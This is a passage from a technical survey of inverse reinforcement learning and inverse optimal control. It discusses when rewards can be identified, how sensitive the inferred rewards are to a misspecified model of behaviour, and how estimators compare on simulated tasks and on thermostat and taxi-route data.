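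This is an example of potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. After discounting, the terms added on entering and leaving each later state cancel, so the total reward changes only by −Φ at the starting state. That change is the same for every course of action, so neither an optimal nor a Boltzmann demonstrator behaves differently.

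Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all the rewards that fit a demonstrator of the causal-entropy kind. If π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and λ is the known weight on randomness, these rewards are

λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

where v can be any function of the state. A count of unknowns explains why. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 40 rewards, but the four probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the behaviour provides only 30 independent numbers. The ten values of v are left over. However, the analyst can estimate π consistently by counting how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state, so this ambiguity is all that remains in the limit.

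An optimal demonstrator's choices show which action is best but not by how much. If a demonstrator sometimes takes the second-best action, the frequency of this error indicates how much worse that action is. Noise in the choices can therefore make the reward easier to identify if the analyst models the noise correctly.

The formula also applies to written text, if the state is the text so far and each action adds a word. Setting v to zero makes the reward for each word λ log π, which a language model that imitates the writer perfectly already provides. Without discounting, and if ending a document carries no reward, the total reward of a document is λ times its log-probability, plus a constant that depends only on how it started. An analyst who uses this reward therefore treats frequency as a measure of quality. A writer who misspells a word 60% of the time would appear to prefer the misspelling,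 however much text the analyst collected.

Demonstrations under a second discount factor can separate explanations that one discount factor leaves tied. With γ = 0.5, the demonstrator who likes the destination values the walk at 0.75 and will usually take the option worth 1 instead, while the demonstrator who likes the walk itself still values it at 1.35. Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations under two discount factors, or in two environments with different transition probabilities, identify the reward up to an added constant if the actions have sufficiently varied effects. The two-room example is too small to meet this condition, since adding 1 to both options in the first room never changes a choice. For linear-quadratic problems with entropy regularisation, they show that a second discount factor is always enough.

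The two conditions also have to differ enough to be useful. The two explanations of the walk differ by 0.6 in value when the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, but by only 0.015 when they are 0.9 and 0.89. The analyst would then need roughly 1,600 times as much data to distinguish them equally well. More generally, Cao and colleagues point out that the equations for v must be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the estimated behaviour don't turn into large errors in the reward.

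A fixed deadline can replace the second discount factor, much as a finite horizon removed the ambiguity in linear-quadratic control. Cao and colleagues assume that the reward doesn't change over time and that the analyst knows the final reward. They also require the demonstrator to be able to reach every state at a common time and to distribute its time among the states in enough different ways.

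An analyst who can design the environments needs only a few to identify the reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives an algorithm that identifies a reward on d states to within ε using on the order of log(d/ε) environments, so doubling the number of states adds only a fixed number of environments. The result requires complete freedom to choose the environments, which an experimenter may have in a simulation but not in a hospital.

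### Errors in the behavioural model that do no harm

The Boltzmann model is at best an approximation to how people choose. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors in the model still allow the analyst to infer the right reward. In their framework, the demonstrator acts on the true reward according to one model, while the analyst assumes another and, with unlimited data, finds a reward that would produce the same behaviour under it. They call the analyst's model robust if this reward is always equivalent to the true one. Equivalence can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

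Suppose the three options in a single decision have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the demonstrator chooses them 50%, 20% and 30% of the time. An analyst who assumes the Boltzmann model will correctly conclude that the first option is best, but will rank the third above the second. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that the analyst can identify the optimal policies if the demonstrator takes every action with some probability and the best actions most often. They also prove that the whole ranking is guaranteed to be right only if the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann model, although the analyst's value of β can be wrong.

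A model that assumes the demonstrator is perfectly optimal tolerates no error in either sense. The maximum-causal-entropy and Boltzmann models preserve the whole ranking only if the error is in the weight on randomness.

Skalse and Abate's result on tolerance for a wrong β applies only if some reward in the analyst's class can reproduce the observed behaviour. If all the weights in the thermostat example were free, multiplying each by four would make up for assuming β = 1 instead of 4. But the model fixes one weight at 1, so no value of θ can match both the average response and the scatter around it, and the estimate moves to 1.38. A normalisation that is harmless in a model of optimal choice can therefore make an estimator inconsistent when the choices are random.

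Skalse and Abate also find that standard models are not robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even if only the optimal policies matter. This criterion is strict because any change in the optimal policies counts as a failure. They suggest that a slightly wrong discount factor would presumably produce a slightly wrong ranking.

### Small model errors and large reward errors

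The later paper *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces equivalence with a distance between rewards. This distance ignores potential shaping and scale, ranges from 0 to 1, and is zero only if the rewards rank all policies in the same order. The paper's results are less encouraging than the earlier suggestion.

They prove that if the behavioural model is continuous and the class of rewards is rich enough, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can move the inferred reward by almost the maximum distance. This can happen when the demonstrator is nearly indifferent. If one of two options is better by 0.01 and β is 1, the demonstrator chooses it 50.25% of the time, so lowering that rate by half a percentage point makes the other option look better. Once the analyst rescales the rewards, the inferred reward is the exact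 opposite of the true one. If the analyst knew that the options differed by at least 1, they would know that the demonstrator chooses the better one at least 73% of the time, and a disturbance that small couldn't reverse the order.

For the discount factor, Skalse and Abate prove that any error at all, however small, can lead to a distance of at least about 0.5, which corresponds to nearly unrelated rewards. The two-room example explains where such errors come from. Suppose the true discount factor is 0.91, so the 1.5 in the other room is worth 1.365, and the analyst assumes 0.9. The following rewards both fit the behaviour:

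| Inferred reward for the walk | Inferred reward in the other room | Value of walking at the true discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.517 | 1.38 |
| 90 | −98.5 | 0.38 |

The first reward is nearly correct. The second wrongly implies that the demonstrator should take the immediate reward of 1, because its two large amounts almost cancel at 0.9 but not at 0.91. An analyst who knows that walking is neutral would never consider the second reward. Errors in the transition probabilities have a similar effect. Adding 100 to the reward for one outcome and subtracting 100 from the reward for another doesn't change the expected reward if the two are equally likely, but raises it by 2 if their true probabilities are 51% and 49%.

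Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the class of rewards might avoid some of these results, if the restricted class still contains the true reward. Their theorems rule out a general guarantee but don't show that errors will be large in a typical application.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a negative and a positive result. The negative result concerns a fixed set of demonstrations with continuous actions. For any model the analyst assumes, they construct a demonstrator whose behaviour is as close to the model as desired, but whose most likely reward parameters, given those demonstrations, are far from the ones the analyst infers. The squared distance between the two sets of parameters is more than half the largest possible.

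The construction raises the probability of exactly the actions in the data. In Hong and colleagues' example, a single recorded action lies in a tiny window where, for one small range of parameters, the demonstrator's probability density is a billion times higher than the model predicts. To keep the KL divergence below 0.01, such a window can contain only about 0.05% of the demonstrator's choices. A large new sample would therefore consist almost entirely of ordinary choices, and the analyst's estimate would be reasonable. The theorem describes a risk in a fixed data set and doesn't show that the estimate converges to a wrong value as the data grow. Hong and colleagues consider the construction adversarial and unlikely in practice.

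Their positive result bounds the expected squared error in the parameters by

(2/c) × the average KL divergence between the true and the assumed behaviour.

The bound requires the log-probability of every action to be strongly concave in the parameters, meaning it curves downwards at a rate of at least c everywhere. With unlimited data, the assumed model fits best at the estimate, so at the true parameters it must fit worse by at least c/2 times the squared error. No model can fit better than the true behaviour, so this loss of fit can't exceed the divergence between the true behaviour and the assumed model at the true parameters.

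Whether this bound is useful depends on c. If a demonstrator with β = 1 chooses between two options and the unknown parameter is the difference in reward, c is about 0.2 when the difference is at most 1, and the factor 2/c is about 10. When the difference can be as large as 5, the factor is about 300, because a demonstrator who almost always picks the better option reveals little about how much better it is.

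The bound also doesn't determine the actual error. In the thermostat example, assuming β = 1 and assuming β = 10 give similar divergences, 0.32 and 0.29, but the estimate of θ is off by 0.38 in the first case and 0.065 in the second.

The bound is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorems. Potential shaping leaves every choice probability unchanged, so if the class of rewards includes shaped versions, the log-probability is flat in some directions and can't be strongly concave. Hong and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a unique best-fitting reward. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate this assumption, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether strong concavity normally holds.

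For two common biases, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence itself. If the demonstrator discounts at γ* and the analyst assumes γ̃, it is at most

2|A|R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)),

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible reward. With five actions, a maximum reward of 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95, the bound is 100. For comparison, a model that chose among the five actions at random would have a divergence of at most 1.6. The formula confirms that the error vanishes as the discount factors converge, but it is too loose to use as an estimate.

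### What happens under simulated biases

Hong and colleagues test the relationship in three small grid worlds. The demonstrator can stop at a waypoint with a reward of 1 or continue past lava to a goal whose larger reward the analyst doesn't know. Moves go in an unintended direction 30% of the time. In one set of tests, the demonstrator underestimates this risk, and in another it discounts the future too heavily. The analyst assumes it has neither bias. The calculations use exact probabilities instead of samples, so any error in the inferred reward would persist with unlimited data.

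The error grows with the divergence, but less than proportionally, and small divergences lead to small errors. Hong and colleagues find the same pattern in a simulated lunar lander with continuous controls, where the landing pad's position is unknown. The demonstrator either misjudges the effect of its thrusters or hasn't finished learning to fly.

These experiments support the optimistic result for simple rewards. Each has only one unknown parameter, so the analyst can't confuse enjoying the journey with wanting to reach the destination. This also rules out the extreme rewards that Skalse and Abate's theorems rely on.

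The error can still be large when the bias is strong. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated demonstrators with several kinds of irrationality and compared an analyst who knew the kind with one who always assumed the Boltzmann model with β = 10. Wrongly assuming the Boltzmann model increased the error far more than changing the kind of irrationality did. In one of their grid worlds, a short-sighted demonstrator sees only the nearby reward at the bottom and goes there. A Boltzmann demonstrator would do so only if the reward at the top were not much larger, so an analyst who assumes the Boltzmann model underestimates the reward at the top.

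### Learning the behavioural model as well

An obvious response to these results is to estimate the behavioural model from the data too. This works in the simple case of estimating β in the thermostat example, because β affects the scatter of the choices but not their average.

It stops working once the model can also explain the average. Suppose the occupant responds to only a fraction b of the signal, so the average choice is bu/θ. The data show that b/θ is 1, which fits both an attentive occupant with b = 1 and θ = 1 and an inattentive one with b = 0.5 and θ = 0.5. If β is free, the scatter doesn't distinguish them either. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help the occupant, because an inattentive occupant would prefer settings twice as far from the usual setting as an attentive one would.

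*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews two attempts to analyse the general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) studied learning the reward and the behavioural model together from one stream of data, with a preference for the simplest combination. They proved that degenerate solutions always exist under this preference. For example, a demonstrator who maximises a reward behaves exactly like one who minimises its negative, and the second description is hardly more complicated than the first. Shah and colleagues (2019) learned the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps and found serious practical difficulties. Hong and colleagues cite them as concluding that the task is hard without prior knowledge of the biases.

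Prior knowledge can take the form of a more realistic model. Skalse and Abate mention versions of inverse reinforcement learning for people who discount hyperbolically, and so are especially impatient about the near future, and for people who dislike risk. Prior knowledge can also come from a task with a known objective. If the analyst knew the occupant's θ in one room, they could estimate b from that room's records, then use it to estimate θ in a second room from the records there. The second estimate would be consistent only if the occupant were equally attentive in both rooms.

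## Simulations in which the true objective is known

In a simulation, the analyst chooses an objective, generates noisy demonstrations from it and compares each estimate with that objective. The analyst can then measure two things the consistency theorems leave open, namely how large the error is after a given number of demonstrations and how far from the truth an inconsistent estimator ends up.

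Most of the experiments below add independent normal errors to records of exactly optimal decisions. The theorems for prediction fitting assume this kind of noise, so the experiments favour prediction-fitting estimators. A simulation can't show whether real noise resembles the simulated noise.

### A linear and a quadratic problem

Aswani and colleagues compared their prediction-fitting estimator, computed by grid search, with the KKT method and the variational-inequality method. They drew between 10 and 1,000 records, added normal noise with variance 1 and repeated each experiment 100 times.

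In the linear problem, an agent chooses x between −1 and 1 to minimise (θ + u)x. The input u is evenly spread between −1 and 1, and the true θ is 1. In the quadratic problem, the agent chooses x between 0 and 1 to minimise x² − (θ + u)x, with u between 0 and 2 and a true θ of 0.5. The estimators use the correct model in both cases. The published average errors are:

| Problem | Method | 10 records | 100 records | 1,000 records |
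|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Prediction fitting | 0.262 | 0.021 | 0.0009 |
| | KKT | 0.869 | 0.826 | 0.817 |
| | Variational inequality | 0.555 | 0.489 | 0.478 |
| Quadratic | Prediction fitting | 0.458 | 0.050 | 0.006 |
| | KKT | 0.507 | 0.075 | 0.024 |
| | Variational inequality | 0.949 | 0.428 | 0.296 |

In the linear problem, θ + u is never negative, so the agent always chooses −1. An estimate of θ below 1 wrongly predicts +1 for the lowest inputs. The KKT estimate settles near 0.18, which predicts +1 instead of −1 for 41% of inputs.

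A short calculation reproduces this figure. Let g = θ + u be the slope of the cost. As in the earlier example with constraints, a record at distance d from the limit towards which the cost falls adds g²d²/(1 + d²) to the KKT loss. When g is positive, that limit is −1, where the agent really is, and the factor d²/(1 + d²) averages 0.344. When g is negative, the limit is +1, and the factor averages 0.715. Averaging over the inputs gives a loss proportional to

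0.344(1 + θ)³ + 0.715(1 − θ)³,

which is smallest at θ ≈ 0.18. The loss there is about a third of the loss at the true value. The same kind of calculation for the variational-inequality method gives an estimate of 0.52, and therefore an error of 0.48, as in the simulation.

The error of prediction fitting falls faster than 1/√n in this problem because θ determines where the decision jumps. Records on either side of a jump locate it to within the gap between neighbouring inputs, which is about 0.002 with 1,000 records. The search grid has a spacing of 0.01 and presumably contains the true value, so an average error of 0.0009 means that at least 91 of the 100 estimates were exactly right. The true value is also at the edge of the allowed range, which helps because the search can't overshoot it. Aswani and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with true values drawn at random from the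 whole range. The prediction-fitting estimates still matched the true values closely, but the estimates from the other two methods did not.

The published heading labels all these figures absolute errors, but the ones for the quadratic problem are probably squared errors. With this much noise and 1,000 records, prediction fitting should have an average absolute error of about 0.06, ten times the published 0.006, and an average squared error of about 0.005. Elsewhere in the paper, Aswani and colleagues report errors of 0.118 for the KKT method and 0.494 for the variational-inequality method on what appears to be the same problem with 1,000 records. These agree with the directly calculated limits of about 0.11 and 0.5. If the published figures are squared errors, the ranking of the methods doesn't change, but the KKT method's absolute error is about twice that of prediction fitting, rather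 than four times.

Aswani and colleagues attribute the difference between the two problems to how often the optimal decision lies on a constraint. It always does in the linear problem but only a quarter of the time in the quadratic one. This explanation fits the KKT method, whose error falls from 0.82 in the linear problem to about 0.12 in the quadratic one. It doesn't fit the variational-inequality method, whose error is about 0.5 in both problems if the quadratic figures are squared errors. The noise in the quadratic problem is as wide as the feasible range, so decisions near a constraint cause bias, as do those on it.

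### When an inconsistent method wins

Aswani and colleagues also fitted the quadratic model to data from a different agent, whose cost is 1.5x² − (1 + u)x. No value of θ reproduces this agent's behaviour, so they measured prediction error instead. The figures below exclude the noise variance of 1, which no method can predict:

| Records | Prediction fitting | KKT | Variational inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
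| 10 | 0.0216 | 0.0168 | 0.0249 |
| 30 | 0.0184 | 0.0124 | 0.0185 |
| 100 | 0.0150 | 0.0151 | 0.0149 |
| 300 | 0.0065 | 0.0150 | 0.0089 |
| 1,000 | 0.0017 | 0.0132 | 0.0042 |

The KKT method is best with 10 or 30 records, all three methods perform equally well at 100, and prediction fitting is best after that. The trade-off between bias and variance explains this pattern. An estimator's average squared error is its squared bias plus its variance. More data reduce the variance of both estimators, but the bias disappears only if the estimator is consistent. With few records, variance makes up most of the error, so an estimator that hardly responds to the data can have the lowest error.

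The KKT method seems to be an extreme case. At θ = 0, the lowest value that Aswani and colleagues allowed, the excess prediction error is 0.0148. The KKT error stays close to this value from 100 records onwards, so the estimate was probably at or near 0 in most repetitions. Always estimating 0, regardless of the data, would have given a lower error than either method did with ten records. The KKT method's advantage in small samples therefore doesn't show that it extracts more information from them.

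The differences are also small compared with the noise. With ten records, the total prediction errors are 1.0216 and 1.0168, which an analyst with only noisy records could hardly tell apart. The measurements are not exact. The published excess error of 0.0017 must be slightly too low, because even the best possible θ, 0.4, has an excess error of 0.0024.

In a second test, the data came from a rule that involves no optimisation, in which the decision is √u, capped at 1. The KKT method's excess error rose from 0.039 with ten records to 0.052 with 1,000, which is again close to the error of 0.053 at θ = 0. More data made the predictions worse because it brought the estimate closer to a bad limit. The variational-inequality method's excess error fell from 0.034 to 0.007 on the same data.

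With ten decisions per record, a grid search is no longer practical, so Aswani and colleagues used their semiparametric algorithm, which smooths the decisions before fitting. On the square-root data with ten records, its excess error was 0.42, higher than the KKT method's 0.36 and the variational-inequality method's 0.35. Its error was lower than the KKT method's by 30 records and lower than the variational-inequality method's by 100. With 1,000 records, its error was 0.07, compared with 0.52 for the KKT method and 0.26 for the variational-inequality method. The number of records a consistent method needs to outperform an inconsistent one therefore depends on the problem and on which consistent method is used.

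### Several unknown parameters

In another experiment, the agent divides a budget between several uses, and the analyst allows each weight to be between 0.5 and 2. All the true weights are 1. With one unknown weight and 1,000 records, the average error of both older methods was exactly 0.5000, because they returned the lower end of the range every time. The semiparametric algorithm had an error of 0.025. If the analyst had allowed weights down to 0.1, the older methods' errors might have been larger, so the simulated error of an inconsistent method can depend on the search range as much as on the method.

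The largest experiment has up to 100 unknown weights, which average 1, and a constraint that changes with the input. Aswani and colleagues report the length of the whole error vector, which grows with the number of weights. Dividing by the square root of that number gives a typical error per weight:

| Unknown weights | Semiparametric | KKT | Variational inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
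| 10 | 0.27 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 1.78 | 0.82 |

The semiparametric error hardly changes, even though the number of input variables grows with the number of weights. With 100 inputs and only 1,000 records, almost no two records have similar inputs, so the consistency theorem can't explain the good performance. Heavy averaging probably removes more error from noise than it adds through distortion.

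### Small errors in joint angles

Researchers who study human movement usually record joint angles to infer how people weigh effort against smoothness. *On the Reliability of Inverse Optimal Control* (Colombel, Daney and Charpillet, 2022) examines how noise affects these inferences. Colombel's doctoral thesis, *Analyse du mouvement humain pour l'assistance à la personne* (2022), describes the design. A simulated arm with two joints makes ten movements, each optimal for a known mixture of eight cost terms: the squared torque, jerk (the rate of change of acceleration), acceleration and mechanical power at each joint.

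According to Bečanović and colleagues, this study found that noise of only 0.1° caused large errors in the weights and trajectories the KKT method recovered. They add that even very slight noise can produce a completely different set of weights.

One likely reason such a small error matters, even when the joints turn through 90°, is that the optimality conditions involve accelerations and torques, which the analyst has to calculate from the angles. If the angles are recorded every 0.01 seconds with independent errors of 0.1°, calculating acceleration from three successive angles produces an error of about 2,450 degrees per second squared. The peak acceleration in a smooth 90° reach lasting 1.2 seconds is only about 360. Filtering the angles first reduces the error but also distorts the movement.

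Prediction fitting avoids this problem because it compares predicted angles with measured angles. The accelerations of the fitted movement come from the model, so they contain no measurement noise.

Colombel and her colleagues responded in two ways. The first was to test whether the data justify an answer at all. They collect the gradients of the cost terms and constraints in a matrix, which has to be singular if the trajectory is optimal, because some combination of weights and multipliers must make the gradients cancel. The analyst then makes three checks:

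- Identifiability: no cost term duplicates another along this trajectory. During a movement at constant speed, for example, acceleration and jerk are both zero, so the data can't separate their weights.
- Singularity: one of the matrix's singular values is much smaller than the rest. With noise, none is exactly zero, so the analyst looks for a sharp drop.
- Feasibility: the resulting weights are positive.

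If some cost terms are redundant, Colombel removes them. If the singular values show no clear drop, or if some weights are negative, she prefers to give no answer. These checks rule out some meaningless estimates, but they don't remove the bias from the estimates that remain.

*Projected Inverse Optimal Control* (Colombel, 2023) summarises the second response, which is to move the recorded trajectory to the nearest one that satisfies the singularity condition before calculating the weights. This is a form of prediction fitting, since it minimises a distance between trajectories. To keep the search small, Colombel describes each joint's movement by a polynomial. A sixth-degree polynomial has seven coefficients, and fixing the position, velocity and acceleration at both ends leaves one free. Each movement of the two-joint arm is then a point in a plane, and the trajectories that satisfy the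 condition form a curve in that plane.

Only a small part of this curve corresponds to positive weights, so the feasibility check is still necessary. The curve's shape also depends on the length, mass and inertia of the arm, so errors in these measurements can lead to wrong weights even without noise in the angles. Bečanović and colleagues object that the singularity condition is slow to compute. They argue that this forces the analyst to use low-degree polynomials, which rule out many possible movements.

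### Accurate trajectories from inaccurate weights

Bečanović and colleagues tested their single-level method, which fits the weights and an optimal trajectory together, on a similar arm. The cost has five terms: joint velocity, joint torque, hand velocity, joint jerk and the change in torque. They simulated a 1.2-second reach and added noise to each joint independently, at 11 levels per joint between 0.1° and 10°. Each estimate used a single demonstration and started from random weights.

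The method took 0.549 seconds on average, compared with 8.240 seconds for a conventional bilevel solver. Bečanović and colleagues report that only a few noise levels caused a significant error in the weights, while the error in the trajectory grew in proportion to the noise. In some cases the weights were clearly wrong but the trajectory still matched well.

They attribute these cases to correlated cost terms, such as joint velocity and jerk. A movement that keeps one of them low tends to keep the other low too, so exchanging weight between them barely changes the best movement. A simpler example shows how much this magnifies errors. Suppose a demonstrator minimises

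a(x − 1)² + (1 − a)(x − 1.1)².

The best decision is x = 1.1 − 0.1a. Moving all the weight from one term to the other changes the decision by only 0.1, so an error in the estimated decision produces an error ten times as large in the estimated weight a. If each record has a measurement error of 0.1, the average of 25 records is typically off by 0.02, and the estimate of a by 0.2. The estimate is consistent, but reducing its typical error to 0.01 takes 10,000 records.

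A wrong weight causes little prediction error as long as the task stays the same. But if the preferred values in a new task are 1 and 3, the best decision is 3 − 2a, and an error of 0.2 in the weight shifts the prediction by 0.4. An analyst who wants the weights should therefore collect demonstrations in situations where clearly different movements minimise the different cost terms. Bečanović and colleagues describe the problem as overfitting and plan to use more than one demonstration.

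The evidence for accurate trajectories is weaker than it looks. The median trajectory error was 2.37°, in a run with noise of about 2.5° at one joint and 0.1° at the other. Fitting a handful of weights to 240 angles should average out most of the noise, so a successful fit should be much closer than that to the true movement. The paper's text defines the error as the distance from the true trajectory, but the symbols in a caption suggest it is the distance from the noisy one. If the caption is right, much of the 2.37° would be noise.

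*Inverse Optimal Control from Incomplete Trajectory Observations* (2018) tested a method based on optimality conditions on a simulated two-joint arm with true objective weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The method uses a longer stretch of the movement when the data are noisier, and the paper concludes that this compensates for the noise. A longer record reduces random error, but it doesn't generally remove the bias that comes from minimising violations of the optimality conditions.

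### Comparing results across studies

The more recent control simulations from 2025 and 2026, described earlier in connection with constraint relaxation and noisy moments, differ from these studies in almost every part of their design:

| Study | Noise | Demonstrations per estimate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aswani and colleagues | Standard deviation 1, mostly with decisions between 0 and 1 | 10 to 1,000 | Two violation-minimising methods |
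| Bečanović and colleagues | 0.1° to 10° | 1 | Speed of a bilevel solver |
| Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger (2025) | 5% in the main comparison | 10 | Two versions of the KKT method |
| Wang, Ringh and Zhang (2026) | 0.01 to 0.1 after rescaling | Up to 1,024 | No uncorrected or prediction-fitting method |

Because of these differences, the published errors can't be used to rank all the methods. The 2025 study compares methods but fixes the number of demonstrations at ten, so it can't separate bias from variance.

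Aswani and colleagues vary the amount of data and compare methods, but their data are extremely noisy. In the quadratic problem, noise makes up about 94% of the variance in the recorded decisions, compared with 20% in the thermostat example. If the standard deviation of the noise fell from 1 to 0.1, the KKT method's limiting error in the quadratic problem would fall only from about 0.11 to about 0.05. Prediction fitting would reach a typical error of 0.05 with about 20 records.

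## Comparisons on human data

A person's true objective is unknown, so we can't measure the error of an estimated objective as we can in a simulation. In *Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human Manipulation Task*, Menner, Worsnop and Zeilinger (2018) describe this lack of a ground truth as the difficulty in evaluating models of human movement. Researchers instead test how well an estimate predicts new behaviour, how stable it is, or whether solving the forward problem with it reproduces the recorded behaviour.

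### What the indirect measures miss

To measure held-out prediction, the analyst fits a model to some of the records and predicts the rest. In the thermostat set-up with one unknown, the average squared error on new records is 0.25 at the true parameter and 0.3125 at the squared-gradient estimate. With human data we would see both numbers, but we wouldn't know whether 0.25 was the lowest possible error or the error of a poor model that omits humidity. Held-out prediction therefore ranks the methods without showing how close the best one is to the truth. Wrong weights can also predict almost as well as the right ones, as they did for the simulated arm movements.

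The ranking can be almost certain before the comparison is run. Prediction fitting minimises the squared error on the training records. If the model has few parameters and there are many records, the training and test errors are nearly equal, so no other way of choosing the same parameters can do much better on the test. The size of the difference in test error is then more informative than which method has the lower error.

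Stability is easy to measure by refitting the model to different subsets of the data, but an inconsistent estimator can be very stable. In the thermostat set-up, the squared-gradient estimate varies less than the prediction-fitting one, but around the wrong value. Estimates will also look alike if the subsets overlap heavily. If an analyst has 15 trials and leaves out one at a time, any two training sets share 13 of their 14 trials, and the standard deviation of the estimates has to be multiplied by roughly 3.7 to give the standard error of the estimate.

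Re-solving the forward problem means computing the optimal behaviour under the estimated weights and comparing it with the recorded behaviour. Prediction fitting already does this, but for a violation-minimising method it is an important separate check, because a small residual doesn't guarantee a good fit. In the thermostat set-up, the average squared gradient is 0.25 at the true parameter and 0.2 at the wrong estimate, although the wrong estimate predicts worse.

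This check is easier to pass when the analyst fixes the start, end and duration of a movement, because many objectives then produce similar paths.

### Thermostat settings

Aswani and colleagues fitted the office thermostat model to records from Sutardja Dai Hall in Berkeley, where occupants can change the settings through a web application. The two unknowns are again θ₁, the weight on saving energy, and θ₂, which sets the preferred temperature. All the records come from one thermostat. In each of 100 repetitions, the researchers split them at random into 1,000 for training and 14,500 for testing, and fitted the model to between 10 and 1,000 of the training records. The average squared errors on the test records, in squared degrees Fahrenheit, were:

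| Method | 10 records | 100 records | 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction fitting | 1.366 | 1.317 | 1.309 |
| KKT | 2.244 | 2.235 | 2.220 |
| Variational inequality | 2.298 | 2.228 | 2.214 |

With 1,000 records, the typical error is about 1.14 degrees for prediction fitting and 1.49 degrees for the other two methods. A bootstrap test gave a p-value below 0.01 for the difference.

More data hardly helped any of the methods. The violation-minimising methods already did much worse than the others with ten records, and increasing the number of records from ten to a thousand reduced their squared errors by only 0.02 and 0.08. Random error would have shrunk much more, so most of the gap must be systematic, as expected from an inconsistent estimator.

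A calculation with invented figures suggests how such a gap could arise. Suppose the outside temperature has a standard deviation of 10 degrees, the chosen setting rises by 0.1 degrees for each degree outside, and the remaining scatter has a variance of 1.31. In the model, the setting rises by 1/(1 + θ₁) degrees for each degree outside. If we ignore the limits on the setting, prediction fitting converges to θ₁ = 9, while minimising the squared gradient converges to about 3.3. With the lower value, the predicted settings rise by 0.23 degrees for each degree outside, more than twice the real rate, and the mean squared error is 1.7 higher than with prediction fitting.

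The study tests how well an imperfect model predicts the occupants' choices, not whether it recovers a true objective. A web application presumably stores each chosen setting exactly, so the scatter in the data comes from the choices themselves and from influences the model omits. The relevant guarantee is therefore risk consistency, which doesn't require the model to be correct.

The result is hard to interpret even as a test of prediction, because Aswani and colleagues don't report a simple benchmark. The model can predict almost the same setting whatever the outdoor temperature. For example, θ₁ = 99 and θ₂ = −394 give a setting of 72 when it is 70 degrees outside and 72.2 when it is 90. An error of 1.31 is good if the recorded settings have a variance of 5, but if their variance is 1.35, the model has learned little more than the average setting. Aswani and colleagues also don't report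 the fitted parameters, so we can't tell whether they are plausible or stable.

The number of records probably overstates the number of decisions. If the 15,500 records covered one year, there would be about 42 a day, which is more often than people usually change a thermostat. Most are probably repeated readings of an unchanged setting. A random split would then put readings from the same afternoon in both the training and test sets, making the test easier than predicting next month's settings. The repeated readings would also make the p-value too small if the bootstrap treated them as independent. Splitting the records by date would avoid much of this problem.

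Several people may also have used the thermostat. Suppose that in the set-up with one unknown, an occupant with θ = 1 is in charge on half the days and one with θ = 3 on the other half. The average response is then two thirds of the signal, and prediction fitting converges to θ = 1.5. This is the best single value for prediction, but it is neither occupant's θ nor the average of the two.

For this model and this thermostat, changing the loss from violations to prediction errors reduced the squared error by about 41%. The study does not show whether the reduction would be as large for other people, a richer model or decisions that are closer to optimal.

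### Taxi routes

Ziebart and colleagues compared several methods on taxi drivers' routes in 2008. They collected GPS records from 25 drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks, and matched them to a map with more than 300,000 road segments. They discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, then trained the models on a fifth of the rest and tested them on 7,403 trips. Their model uses 22 route features, with the same weights for all drivers.

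They compared four approaches:

- **Travel time.** This benchmark predicts the fastest route, based on the speed of each road.
- **Maximum margin.** This method looks for weights that make each recorded route cheaper than every alternative, by a margin that grows with the difference between the routes. It penalises any shortfall.
- **Action-based.** This model applies the Boltzmann formula to each turn.
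- **Maximum entropy.** This model applies the Boltzmann formula to whole routes.

Maximum margin is closely related to violation minimisation, because its loss is the margin plus the amount by which the recorded route falls short of optimal. Ziebart and colleagues argue that maximum margin has serious drawbacks when no single set of weights makes the recorded behaviour better than every alternative, as is usual with imperfect drivers.

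Each model received the start and destination of a test trip and had to predict the route:

| Model | Distance shared with the actual route | Trips at least 90% correct | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
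| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Ziebart and colleagues report that maximum entropy is significantly better than the other models on every measure, at the 1% level. It beats the better action-based version by only about one percentage point of distance correctly predicted and about 165 more trips that are at least 90% correct. Its lead over maximum margin is larger, at 3.5 percentage points of distance and 6.4 points in the share of trips at least 90% correct. Both probabilistic models predict better than maximum margin, which penalises departures from optimality. This is some evidence for modelling drivers' errors explicitly.

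The two action-based rows use the same weights and differ only in how the model turns them into a prediction. This alone changes the shared distance by 0.44 points, so not every difference in the table reflects better or worse weights.

The log-probability is a more demanding measure because it accounts for all the routes a driver might have chosen. If the logarithms are natural, the maximum-entropy model gives the actual route a typical probability of about 1 in 940, compared with 1 in 2,700 for the action-based model. However, the comparison may favor the maximum-entropy model. To save time, Ziebart and colleagues fitted it to a limited set of reasonably good routes. If they also used this set to calculate the log-probabilities, the model had fewer routes to divide its probability among. The paper is inconsistent about whether these figures refer to the training trips or the test trips.

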